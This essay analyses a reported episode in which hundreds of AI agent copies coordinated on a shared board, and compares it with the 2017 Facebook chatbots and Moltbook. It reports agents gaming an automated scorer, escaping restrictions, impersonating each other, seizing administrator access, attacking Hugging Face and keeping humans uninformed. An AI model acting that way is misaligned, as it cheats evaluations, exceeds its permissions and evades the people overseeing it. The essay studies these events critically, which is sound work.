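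Patel emphasises that nearly all the agents were copies of one model with similar instructions. "It's like one guy, really," he says. If so, the agents avoided much of what makes teamwork hard for people, who have to reconcile different habits and interests and work out whom to trust. A thousand copies that agree on a plan therefore show less skill at reaching agreement than a thousand strangers would. Dividing work may be harder for copies, though, because they will tend to choose the same part. PHASEONE[big]'s assignments were partly meant to avoid this.

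A crowd can be very effective without much coordination, and many of the agents did not need an assignment. Patel compares the rush to attack Hugging Face with people joining a riot because one is going on, and Cotra agrees that there was "a little bit of that vibe".

### Invented or borrowed rules

The agents usually introduced rules after something went wrong. They set up mailboxes when the main list became hard to manage, and they began to sign messages after one agent impersonated another. This timing suggests they were responding to problems and not just repeating project management terms.

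But the agents didn't invent these solutions. Programmers have long reserved shared files, objected to one another's changes and signed messages with private keys, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about these practices. Cotra similarly traces the agents' ideas of sacrifice and "the collective" to their training on human text, and adds that the agents sometimes combine such concepts. For example, one message uses "permadeath", a term from video games, when asking an agent to accept that it might ruin its own task for good.

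The agents' skill was in choosing a known rule that fitted the problem and getting others to use it. This falls short of inventing a rule, but human teams do the same. A new company that copies another's holiday policy isn't badly organised. The more serious weakness is that many agents ignored holds and at least one trusted a signature without checking it.

### Risks taken for the group

Some agents did things that could only benefit others. One agent set up an alert, noting that it would not see the result after it stopped but that setting up the alert "would be altruistic". SC Media reports that, according to Wallace, agents reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time.

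The agents often risked less than it seems. Many believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they thought the scorer would hold against them. An agent called EARLY[big] still had a large budget when others urged it to risk its task. It hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Recruiters used the same argument on others. Cotra says the altruism "was not absolute", since agents would accept a loss for a large benefit to the group but not for a small one.

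This is a reasonable way to make such decisions, and it may be more useful to a group than unconditional sacrifice, but it is mostly evidence of propensity. Patel suggests that training may have given several agents a shared reward, so that each gained when another did well. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, a different training method might produce an equally able model that refuses to take risks for others. An older model might also have cooperated as readily after the same training, in which case the July agents' willingness would not be a sign of higher ability.

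### How much the coordination helped

Most of the coordination did not help the agents get the score they were trying to get. Cotra points out that within four hours of the first message, the board contained a confirmed way to pass every task. The check the agents feared did not exist, so they could have submitted their answers and stopped.

The agents could not be sure of that, and it would be harsh to judge their teamwork only by a mistaken belief about the scorer. The milestones are a better measure, but Wijk and colleagues doubt how much of the coordination helped. They also warn that, without more experiments or deeper investigation, it is hard to know how difficult some of the milestones were.

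They are more confident that a lone agent could not have done some of the experiments, such as the alerts. The group certainly has an advantage here, but it comes from having another agent still running to read the message. Two agents with a shared file would have the same advantage, even if their ability were modest.

There is good evidence that the group did things no single agent could do, and that its members contributed different pieces. The evidence about how skilfully they coordinated is weaker, because pooling the findings of hundreds of agents could account for much of the gain.

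### What transfer would have to show

The July group worked on one kind of task. To show general capability, researchers would have to find that similar agents also coordinate well on unrelated work, such as planning a conference or combining contradictory medical records. The tasks should have different dependencies, and the agents should sometimes work with agents that run on other models.

Strong agents do well on many tasks alone, so good group results across many tasks would not be enough to show a general ability to coordinate. Researchers would also have to measure how much each group gains over the same agents working separately with the same total budget. If the models and arrangements that gain most on one task also tend to gain most on the others, that would be evidence of a general ability. Controlled tests so far suggest that stronger models usually coordinate better, with exceptions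 such as GPT-5.4.

There is some evidence that the agents' tendencies carry over to other tasks. The agents on the German wiki had ordinary questions to look up, and they too found a place to share answers. Cotra also mentions an OpenAI model that was given an impossible biology task, broke out of its restricted environment and cheated. She concludes that the July agents' behaviour is better explained by their tasks being impossible than by the tasks being about hacking. But the biology case involved cheating, not coordination, and the wiki case is stronger evidence that agents will share information than that they work together well.

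A model may also show a skill in one setting but not in another. Cotra notes that the models behind these agents can give a chatbot user sensible advice about a difficult relative, which takes some understanding of people. On the board, though, the agents hardly thought about how people might react to them. The agents that gained administrator access on 19 July were so conspicuous that OpenAI noticed and soon shut them down. Cotra suspects that the agents ignored people because they were focused on an automated scorer, and that they could have planned around human observers if they had expected any. If she is right, the agents can do more than their behavior on the board suggests.

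### What human groups suggest

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people and found that someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. They summarise this pattern with a single number, the general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, joint tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources.

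Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in one study and 44% in another. It was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members (a correlation of 0.15) and to that of its most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and if they shared the talking more evenly.

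Other researchers have disputed these findings. *The structure of group task performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed data from this line of research and found little support for a general factor. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) tested 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Studies of groups that communicate through computers, which are closer to the agents' situation, have had conflicting results. Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) found a general factor in groups that used only text chat, while Barlow and Dennis (2016) found none in their online groups.

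The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), covers 1,356 groups from 22 studies. It supports a general factor of collective intelligence and finds that how members work together predicts this factor better than their individual skill does. This is the best evidence for Woolley's view, but she is one of the paper's authors, so an independent group should repeat the analysis.

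The dispute affects what one can learn from the July board. If Bates and Gupta are right and the same holds for agents, a group's success is mostly evidence that its members are able, and testing a single agent would reveal much of the same thing. If Woolley is right, very able models can still work poorly as a team, so researchers have to test groups directly. "Explosion in intelligence" could refer to a discovery about the agents or a different one about the group.

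Woolley and colleagues could look for a general factor only because they had many groups that each did several tasks. The July board is one group with one kind of task, so even impressive results can't reveal such a factor. Running more copies wouldn't solve this, because a hundred groups with the same model and instructions are closer to one group measured a hundred times. A study of agents would have to vary both the model and the instructions.

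### How far an excerpt should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's opinion. Let H be the claim that these agents can coordinate about as well as a competent human team on many unrelated tasks, and let E be the evidence. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / [P(E | H)P(H) + P(E | not H)P(not H)]

Suppose that a reader thinks H has a 30% chance of being true. (The numbers here are only for illustration.) She then reads an excerpt in which one agent hands its work to another and the second agent thanks it. She would expect to see such an excerpt with probability 0.8 if H were true. But copies of a model that had learned to collaborate in training could easily produce one without any general ability, so she gives it a probability of 0.6 if H is false. Her new estimate is

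(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

Now suppose that she reads about an experiment instead. Researchers drew a random sample of unrelated tasks, and groups of agents did as well on them as practised human teams. She again gives this result a probability of 0.8 if H is true, but only 0.1 if it is false. Her estimate becomes

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%

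The excerpt and the experimental result are equally likely if H is true, but the result is much stronger evidence for H because it would be surprising if H were false. Training to collaborate, shared habits and borrowed conventions matter as rival explanations, even when nobody can prove them, because they make the excerpt less surprising if H is false.

Excerpts that the same analysts chose from the same board because they were striking are far from independent, so reading more of them helps less than reading independent ones would. Five independent excerpts of the same strength would raise her estimate from 30% to about 64%. But if someone searching tens of thousands of messages would almost certainly have found five such striking excerpts whether or not H was true, she should stay at about 30%.

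Her conclusion also depends on her starting point. A sceptic who began at 10% would reach only about 47% after the same experiment, so the two could accept the result and still disagree about whether H is more likely than not.

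## What happens when striking transcripts are taken at face value?

Most people with an opinion about AI agents' messages have seen only a few quotations. In 2017, and again in early 2026, such quotations led to headlines about AI systems conspiring in secret, and people who checked the stories found much duller explanations. The quotations from the July board were genuine, but commentators disagreed sharply about what they meant. Some experts had made the opposite mistake and dismissed early reports of the messages, though those reports turned out to be true.

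### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology trained chatbots to divide a few books, hats and balls between themselves (Lewis, Yarats et al., *Deal or No Deal?*). Each chatbot had its own point values for the items and couldn't see its partner's. The chatbots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved by trial and error with a partner.

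When both chatbots learned at once, they drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept one fixed and regularly retrained the other on human negotiations. They mention the drift only briefly, to explain their method, and never call it a secret language.

The paper came out in June, and at the end of July newspapers turned the drift into a bigger story. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reprinted an exchange in which one chatbot kept repeating "to me to me to me" and the other wrote "i i can i i i everything else". The Sun asked, "Are machines taking over?" The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", as Kahn recalls in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026).

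Facebook had not shut anything down out of fear. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* quotes the researcher Mike Lewis explaining that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". Another researcher, Dhruv Batra, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017). He complained that reporters had confused changing an experiment's parameters with unplugging an AI.

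The chatbots' shorthand may have had some meaning. Kahn translated the second chatbot's line as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", while The Register doubted that the chatbots were using a language. A printed excerpt can't show who is right. That would require changing the number of repeated words and checking whether the partner then agreed to a different deal. Ryan Lowe, who later led the study of signalling and listening described earlier, told The Register that such drift was a "very general phenomenon" and "nothing to be concerned about".

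Lewis and colleagues also wrote that their chatbots had "learnt to deceive", because they sometimes asked for an item that was worth nothing to them and later gave it up as if making a concession. They reported numerous cases but didn't count them or check how often a chatbot trained only to imitate people did the same. The most successful chatbot simulated how the conversation might continue after each possible message and picked the one with the best average result. Asking for a worthless item could give the best average result even if the chatbot had no model of what its partner believed.

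The scores are better evidence of what the chatbots could do. Against a chatbot that only imitated people, the most successful version averaged 8.3 points out of 10 and its partner 4.2. Against people, it led by just 4.6 to 4.2, and 43% of its negotiations ended without a deal.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. People set up agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program, and connected them to the forum. Within days, posts appeared in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and called for a private language.

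Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called what was happening on Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, iAfrica reports. "Takeoff" means a rapid rise in AI capability. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the screenshots he was quoting were fake. Elon Musk said the launch marked the "very early stages of the singularity", which Associated Press (2026) explains as the point when AI could surpass human intelligence.

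The security company Wiz soon found that outsiders could read and change the forum's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents had 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents each, and that people could post while posing as agents. According to Fortune, Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The database alone can't show how many posts people wrote themselves, since someone can own 88 agents and let them write their own posts.

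Kahn describes a researcher who checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. The researcher traced two of them to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist. According to Futurism, Karpathy later called the forum a "dumpster fire" and admitted that he might have overhyped it.

AI agents may really have written some of the other posts about secrecy. But Batra told Kahn that "at this point, we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo," because language models learn from huge amounts of human text, including science fiction and probably the coverage of his own 2017 experiment.

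Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from the agents' own activity across 226,938 posts. The method relies on timing. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any time, which should make its timing less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

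CoV = σ / μ

Here μ is the average time between an account's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those times. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The remaining accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

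Li also looked for the first post about each of six popular subjects and compared how common each one was before and after a shutdown of about 44 hours.

| Subject | Timing of the first account to post about it | Fall in its share of content after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| The crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
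| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Agents writing about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| A secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

Li emphasises that none of the six subjects began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this could easily have happened by chance. Only four of the accounts that started them had a timing score, and only 15.3% of all scored accounts looked autonomous. With four accounts drawn at random, the chance that none would look autonomous is 51% (0.847⁴).

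The declines after the shutdown are also hard to interpret. The phrase "my human" came from the forum's suggestions to agents, yet its use fell more than discussion of three subjects that Li attributes to people.

An agent can also post irregularly without human help. If it wakes every four hours and posts one time in four, its expected score is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87, well above Li's limit for autonomy. If Li's calculation included the shutdown, even a perfectly regular agent could score above the limit for human influence, since twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 give a score of about 1.4.

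Li's main check on the method was which accounts returned first, since owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, but elsewhere writes that regular agents resumed before human operators did. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the 54.8% is at best a rough guess at how many accounts had human help.

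The agents showed little sign of working together. When one account commented on another's post, the second commented on one of the first's posts only about 1% of the time. The closest coordination came from four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments Li first collected, almost all on a single day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li thinks one person's script was probably responsible, although the comments were more varied than one would expect from a script. A reader who assumed the accounts were independent agents could have mistaken this for impressive teamwork.

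Some researchers made that assumption. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), another study of the forum, states that there were "no human users in the interaction loop". A post's popularity didn't show that it was typical either. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of the upvotes, and people could upvote posts too.

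Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests asking whether a post has real causes and effects. For example, if an agent on Moltbook complained that its owner made it work on a cryptocurrency site, outsiders usually couldn't tell whether it had that job.

### "Agent civilizations"

Investigators could often answer such questions about the July board because they had the agents' transcripts. The argument that followed was mostly about how to describe their findings.

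Patel's essay "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations" appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast website within days of the report by Wijk and colleagues. It describes three "civilizations": the agents that wrote to one another from May to early July, those on the July board, and the later agents that found the board and took control of part of OpenAI's systems. Patel compares PHASEONE10841 to Philip of Macedon and its successor, PHASEONE[big], to Alexander the Great. He writes that agents "died" when their runs ended and some made a "sacrifice" for the others. The essay went viral, and Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* describes the criticism that followed.

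Patel defended his wording in an addendum. Over a thousand agents had formed a secret channel, organised hierarchies and procedures, and pursued shared goals, and many had knowingly made sacrifices for them. The agents called themselves a "collective", and he says he would call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization. He also thinks nobody can make sense of this behaviour without words such as "intention" and "collaboration". For him, the main question is whether smarter models could manipulate the training of their successors, whatever vocabulary people use.

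Critics objected that his wording implies the agents have minds, and that it exaggerates how skilled they were. Either could be right without the other.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth's main concern, Gizmodo reports, was that giving human qualities to these systems could lead people to conclude that they are conscious and deserve legal rights. Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that the word "civilization" encourages readers to imagine motives and a society before anyone has established that they exist. One agent wrote of an "emotional check" before deciding whether to risk its task, but Olson sees no evidence that it felt any emotion.

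Patel goes beyond the evidence in places. He writes that agents became "giddy with excitement" when they found the board, but capital letters and exclamation marks can't establish that. The agents' use of the word "collective" doesn't help his case much either. Language models learned that word from people, so using it doesn't show that an agent belongs to a civilization, just as announcing a church on Moltbook doesn't show that the post's author is religious.

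Still, one can speak of an agent's goals and beliefs without claiming that it feels anything. A reader made this point in a comment on *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, computer scientist Cal Newport's reply to Patel. The reader argued that the agents wouldn't have done many of the things they did if they hadn't "believed" that the scorer would look at how they reached their answers. Researchers could test this by giving similar agents an accurate description of the scorer.

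Cal Newport thought that talk of a "swarm" made something mundane sound frightening. He explained that when an agent's prompt grows too long, the agent can pass part of the job to a second agent that starts afresh. Many coding tools work this way, but the July agents had separate tasks and found one another without permission. After several readers pointed this out, Newport added a correction on 1 September 2026. He acknowledged that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent agents, and passed on the point that the model's training in cooperation may have made their messages "somewhat expected".

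His other criticisms don't depend on the part he corrected. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its actions, and a model trained on science fiction may reproduce its plots. Both are good reasons to distrust claims about the agents' motives. But the agents still sent the messages, shared the files and broke into Hugging Face, even if all their written reasoning was invented.

In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio objects that "1,200 agents" suggests 1,200 different systems, when nearly all were runs of one model. He calls them a "stochastic flock", after the description of language models as parrots that repeat patterns in text. He writes that running a thousand agents may only be a chance to make the same mistake a thousand times. The July agents' shared belief in a check that did not exist fits this account. He also finds it unsurprising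 that a model trained to collaborate would leave notes.

One of Newport's readers replied that models often delegate work to helpers, but here hundreds of agents with different goals organised themselves without a manager, and it wasn't obvious that they could do so effectively. Training may explain why the agents wrote to one another, but it doesn't show how well they would work together.

Some of Patel's comparisons exaggerate the agents' organisation. Alexander commanded an army, whereas PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board and had no way to punish an agent that ignored them. Patel also writes that even the Mafia would envy the agents' silence, since none of them alerted a human. But the investigators' search found only a handful that had considered doing so, so the idea seems to have come up too rarely for the agents to need a code of silence. He also credits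 the July agents' "sacrifice" with allowing later agents to pass the test, although nobody has shown that the later agents needed the earlier work.

Patel's case for the word "sacrifice" is better. Some critics had suggested that the agents helped others only because they had already ruined their own chances. He responds by quoting KAM1196A, which hesitated to throw away its remaining budget before it agreed to risk its task, so it evidently believed it was giving something up. But in the same passage, it reasoned that an earlier error had already lowered the value of its own run.

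An essay labeled as AI-assisted in Venkatesh Rao's newsletter, Contraptions, calls this kind of exaggeration "narrative overcompletion." A real resemblance reminds people of a familiar story, and they then add details from the story that nobody observed. An investigator can observe that an agent used its remaining budget on an experiment that could help only others, but the loyalty and the "brave comrades" in Patel's account come from war stories.

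The same essay also criticises people who saw only a security failure. Poor security may explain how the agents got out, but not why they shared discoveries and divided up work. The essay proposes testing this by fixing the security mistakes, giving many agents difficult separate tasks and a safe shared place to write, and seeing whether they organise themselves again.

Other critics were more concerned about responsibility. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI turned off the models' safeguards, gave them impossible tasks and did not monitor them. Olson thinks that words such as "rogue" make it easy to forget OpenAI's part in what happened. This complaint about emphasis is fair, but it has little bearing on the agents' skill, because a company can be careless with a very capable system.

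Patel kept his wording but added a clarification from an OpenAI researcher, who said that the machines the later agents took over were separate from those with access to the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### When scepticism was the mistake

Cotra began the investigation expecting much less than she found. She had seen reports that agents were "leaving notes" to each other and thought the reports might be garbled. Agents often summarise their own work when they run short of memory, so perhaps someone had mistaken these summaries for messages, or agents had occasionally come across one another's files. She also supposed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. The investigators found several places where agents had been writing to one another, including the July board.

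Her guesses were reasonable, since agents do all of these ordinary things, and Moltbook had recently given people good reason to distrust stories about agents talking in secret. Newport's first account of the swarm went wrong in much the same way, because he assumed that this group worked the way groups of agents usually do. People can fill a gap in the evidence with an ordinary explanation as easily as with a dramatic one, and the mistake is harder to notice because the ordinary explanation sounds responsible.

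This kind of mistake can also have more serious consequences. In early July, the agents sent so many messages that they crashed the software service they were using. OpenAI noticed the crash and fixed a flaw that the agents had exploited. But according to Patel's summary of OpenAI's report, the staff responsible for detecting incidents did not realise that agents had been using the service to communicate. Days later, agents started the July board on the same service, and many of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

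If only one in ten stories about agents conspiring were true, someone who dismissed them all would be right 90% of the time but would miss every real case. Past false alarms are a good reason to check a new story before repeating it, but they don't prove it false.

It helps if sceptics say when their explanation would stop applying. In February 2026, Kahn argued that Moltbook's agents had no strategic reason to want private channels, because the models behind them were no longer learning from their actions. He added that agents trained to cooperate through trial and error might well develop ways of communicating that people would struggle to follow. OpenAI had trained the main July model to collaborate, so Kahn's reason for dismissing Moltbook was no reason to dismiss the reports about notes. (The July messages were mostly abbreviated English, though, and not a new language.)

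### Which anecdotes held up

Four things help separate reliable stories from unreliable ones: where the text came from, whether a full record exists, whether someone can trace the author, and whether outsiders can check the story.

| | Facebook's chatbots | Viral Moltbook posts | The July board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | A real experiment | Screenshots, some of them fake | OpenAI's copy of the board |
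| Full record | The press showed an excerpt, but the researchers had published their paper, code and data | Public posts, without the agents' transcripts | Nearly all messages, and about 1,300 transcripts |
| Author | Two known chatbots | Often impossible to establish | Traceable for almost every message in a random sample |
| Outside access | Anyone could read the paper and use the code | Anyone could collect posts | Three investigators, on OpenAI's terms |

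The Facebook exchange was authentic, and nobody disputed who had written it. But most readers didn't know why the researchers had changed the experiment, although the paper had been public for weeks. A genuine quotation can therefore support a false story if readers don't know its context.

Researchers had plenty of public Moltbook posts to analyse, but collecting more could not show them which posts people had written, because the forum had never reliably recorded that. The German wiki was a better source because researchers could compare its posts with server logs.

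The handover from PHASEONE10841 to PHASEONE[big] on the July board held up well because the investigators could follow it in both agents' transcripts. The weak point was that outsiders don't yet have the access they need to repeat the work.

Good records can also show that nobody knows how an episode ended. KAM1196A is one of Patel's main examples of an agent that knowingly sacrificed itself, but the agent may never have run the experiment.
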